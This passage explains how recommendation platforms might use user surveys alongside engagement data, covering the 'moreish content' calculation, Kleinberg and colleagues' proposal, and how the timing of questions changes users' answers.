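Users can also say how long they wanted to stay. If they wanted two items and watched five, setting the three extra items equal to p/(1 − p) gives p = 0.75. But minimising unwanted use would be a poor objective, because unwanted use is zero for someone who never visits. In the example where moreish content was also more enjoyable, users were best off with one unwanted item per session.

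Surveys produce far less data than clicks and viewing times, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a good guide, rather than as the only thing to optimise. This helps only if the users who answer are similar to those who do not, and if their answers are accurate. People may idealise how they want to spend their time, as they did when forecasting their gym visits, so a platform that followed their answers closely might recommend many lectures they would not watch.

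The timing of the question also matters. A user may want the next video when asked mid-session but regret the whole evening when asked the next morning. Asking at both times would show the platform how much the answers differ. If it then ranks videos by the morning answers alone, it has adopted the long-run view and should be able to explain to users why those answers count for more.
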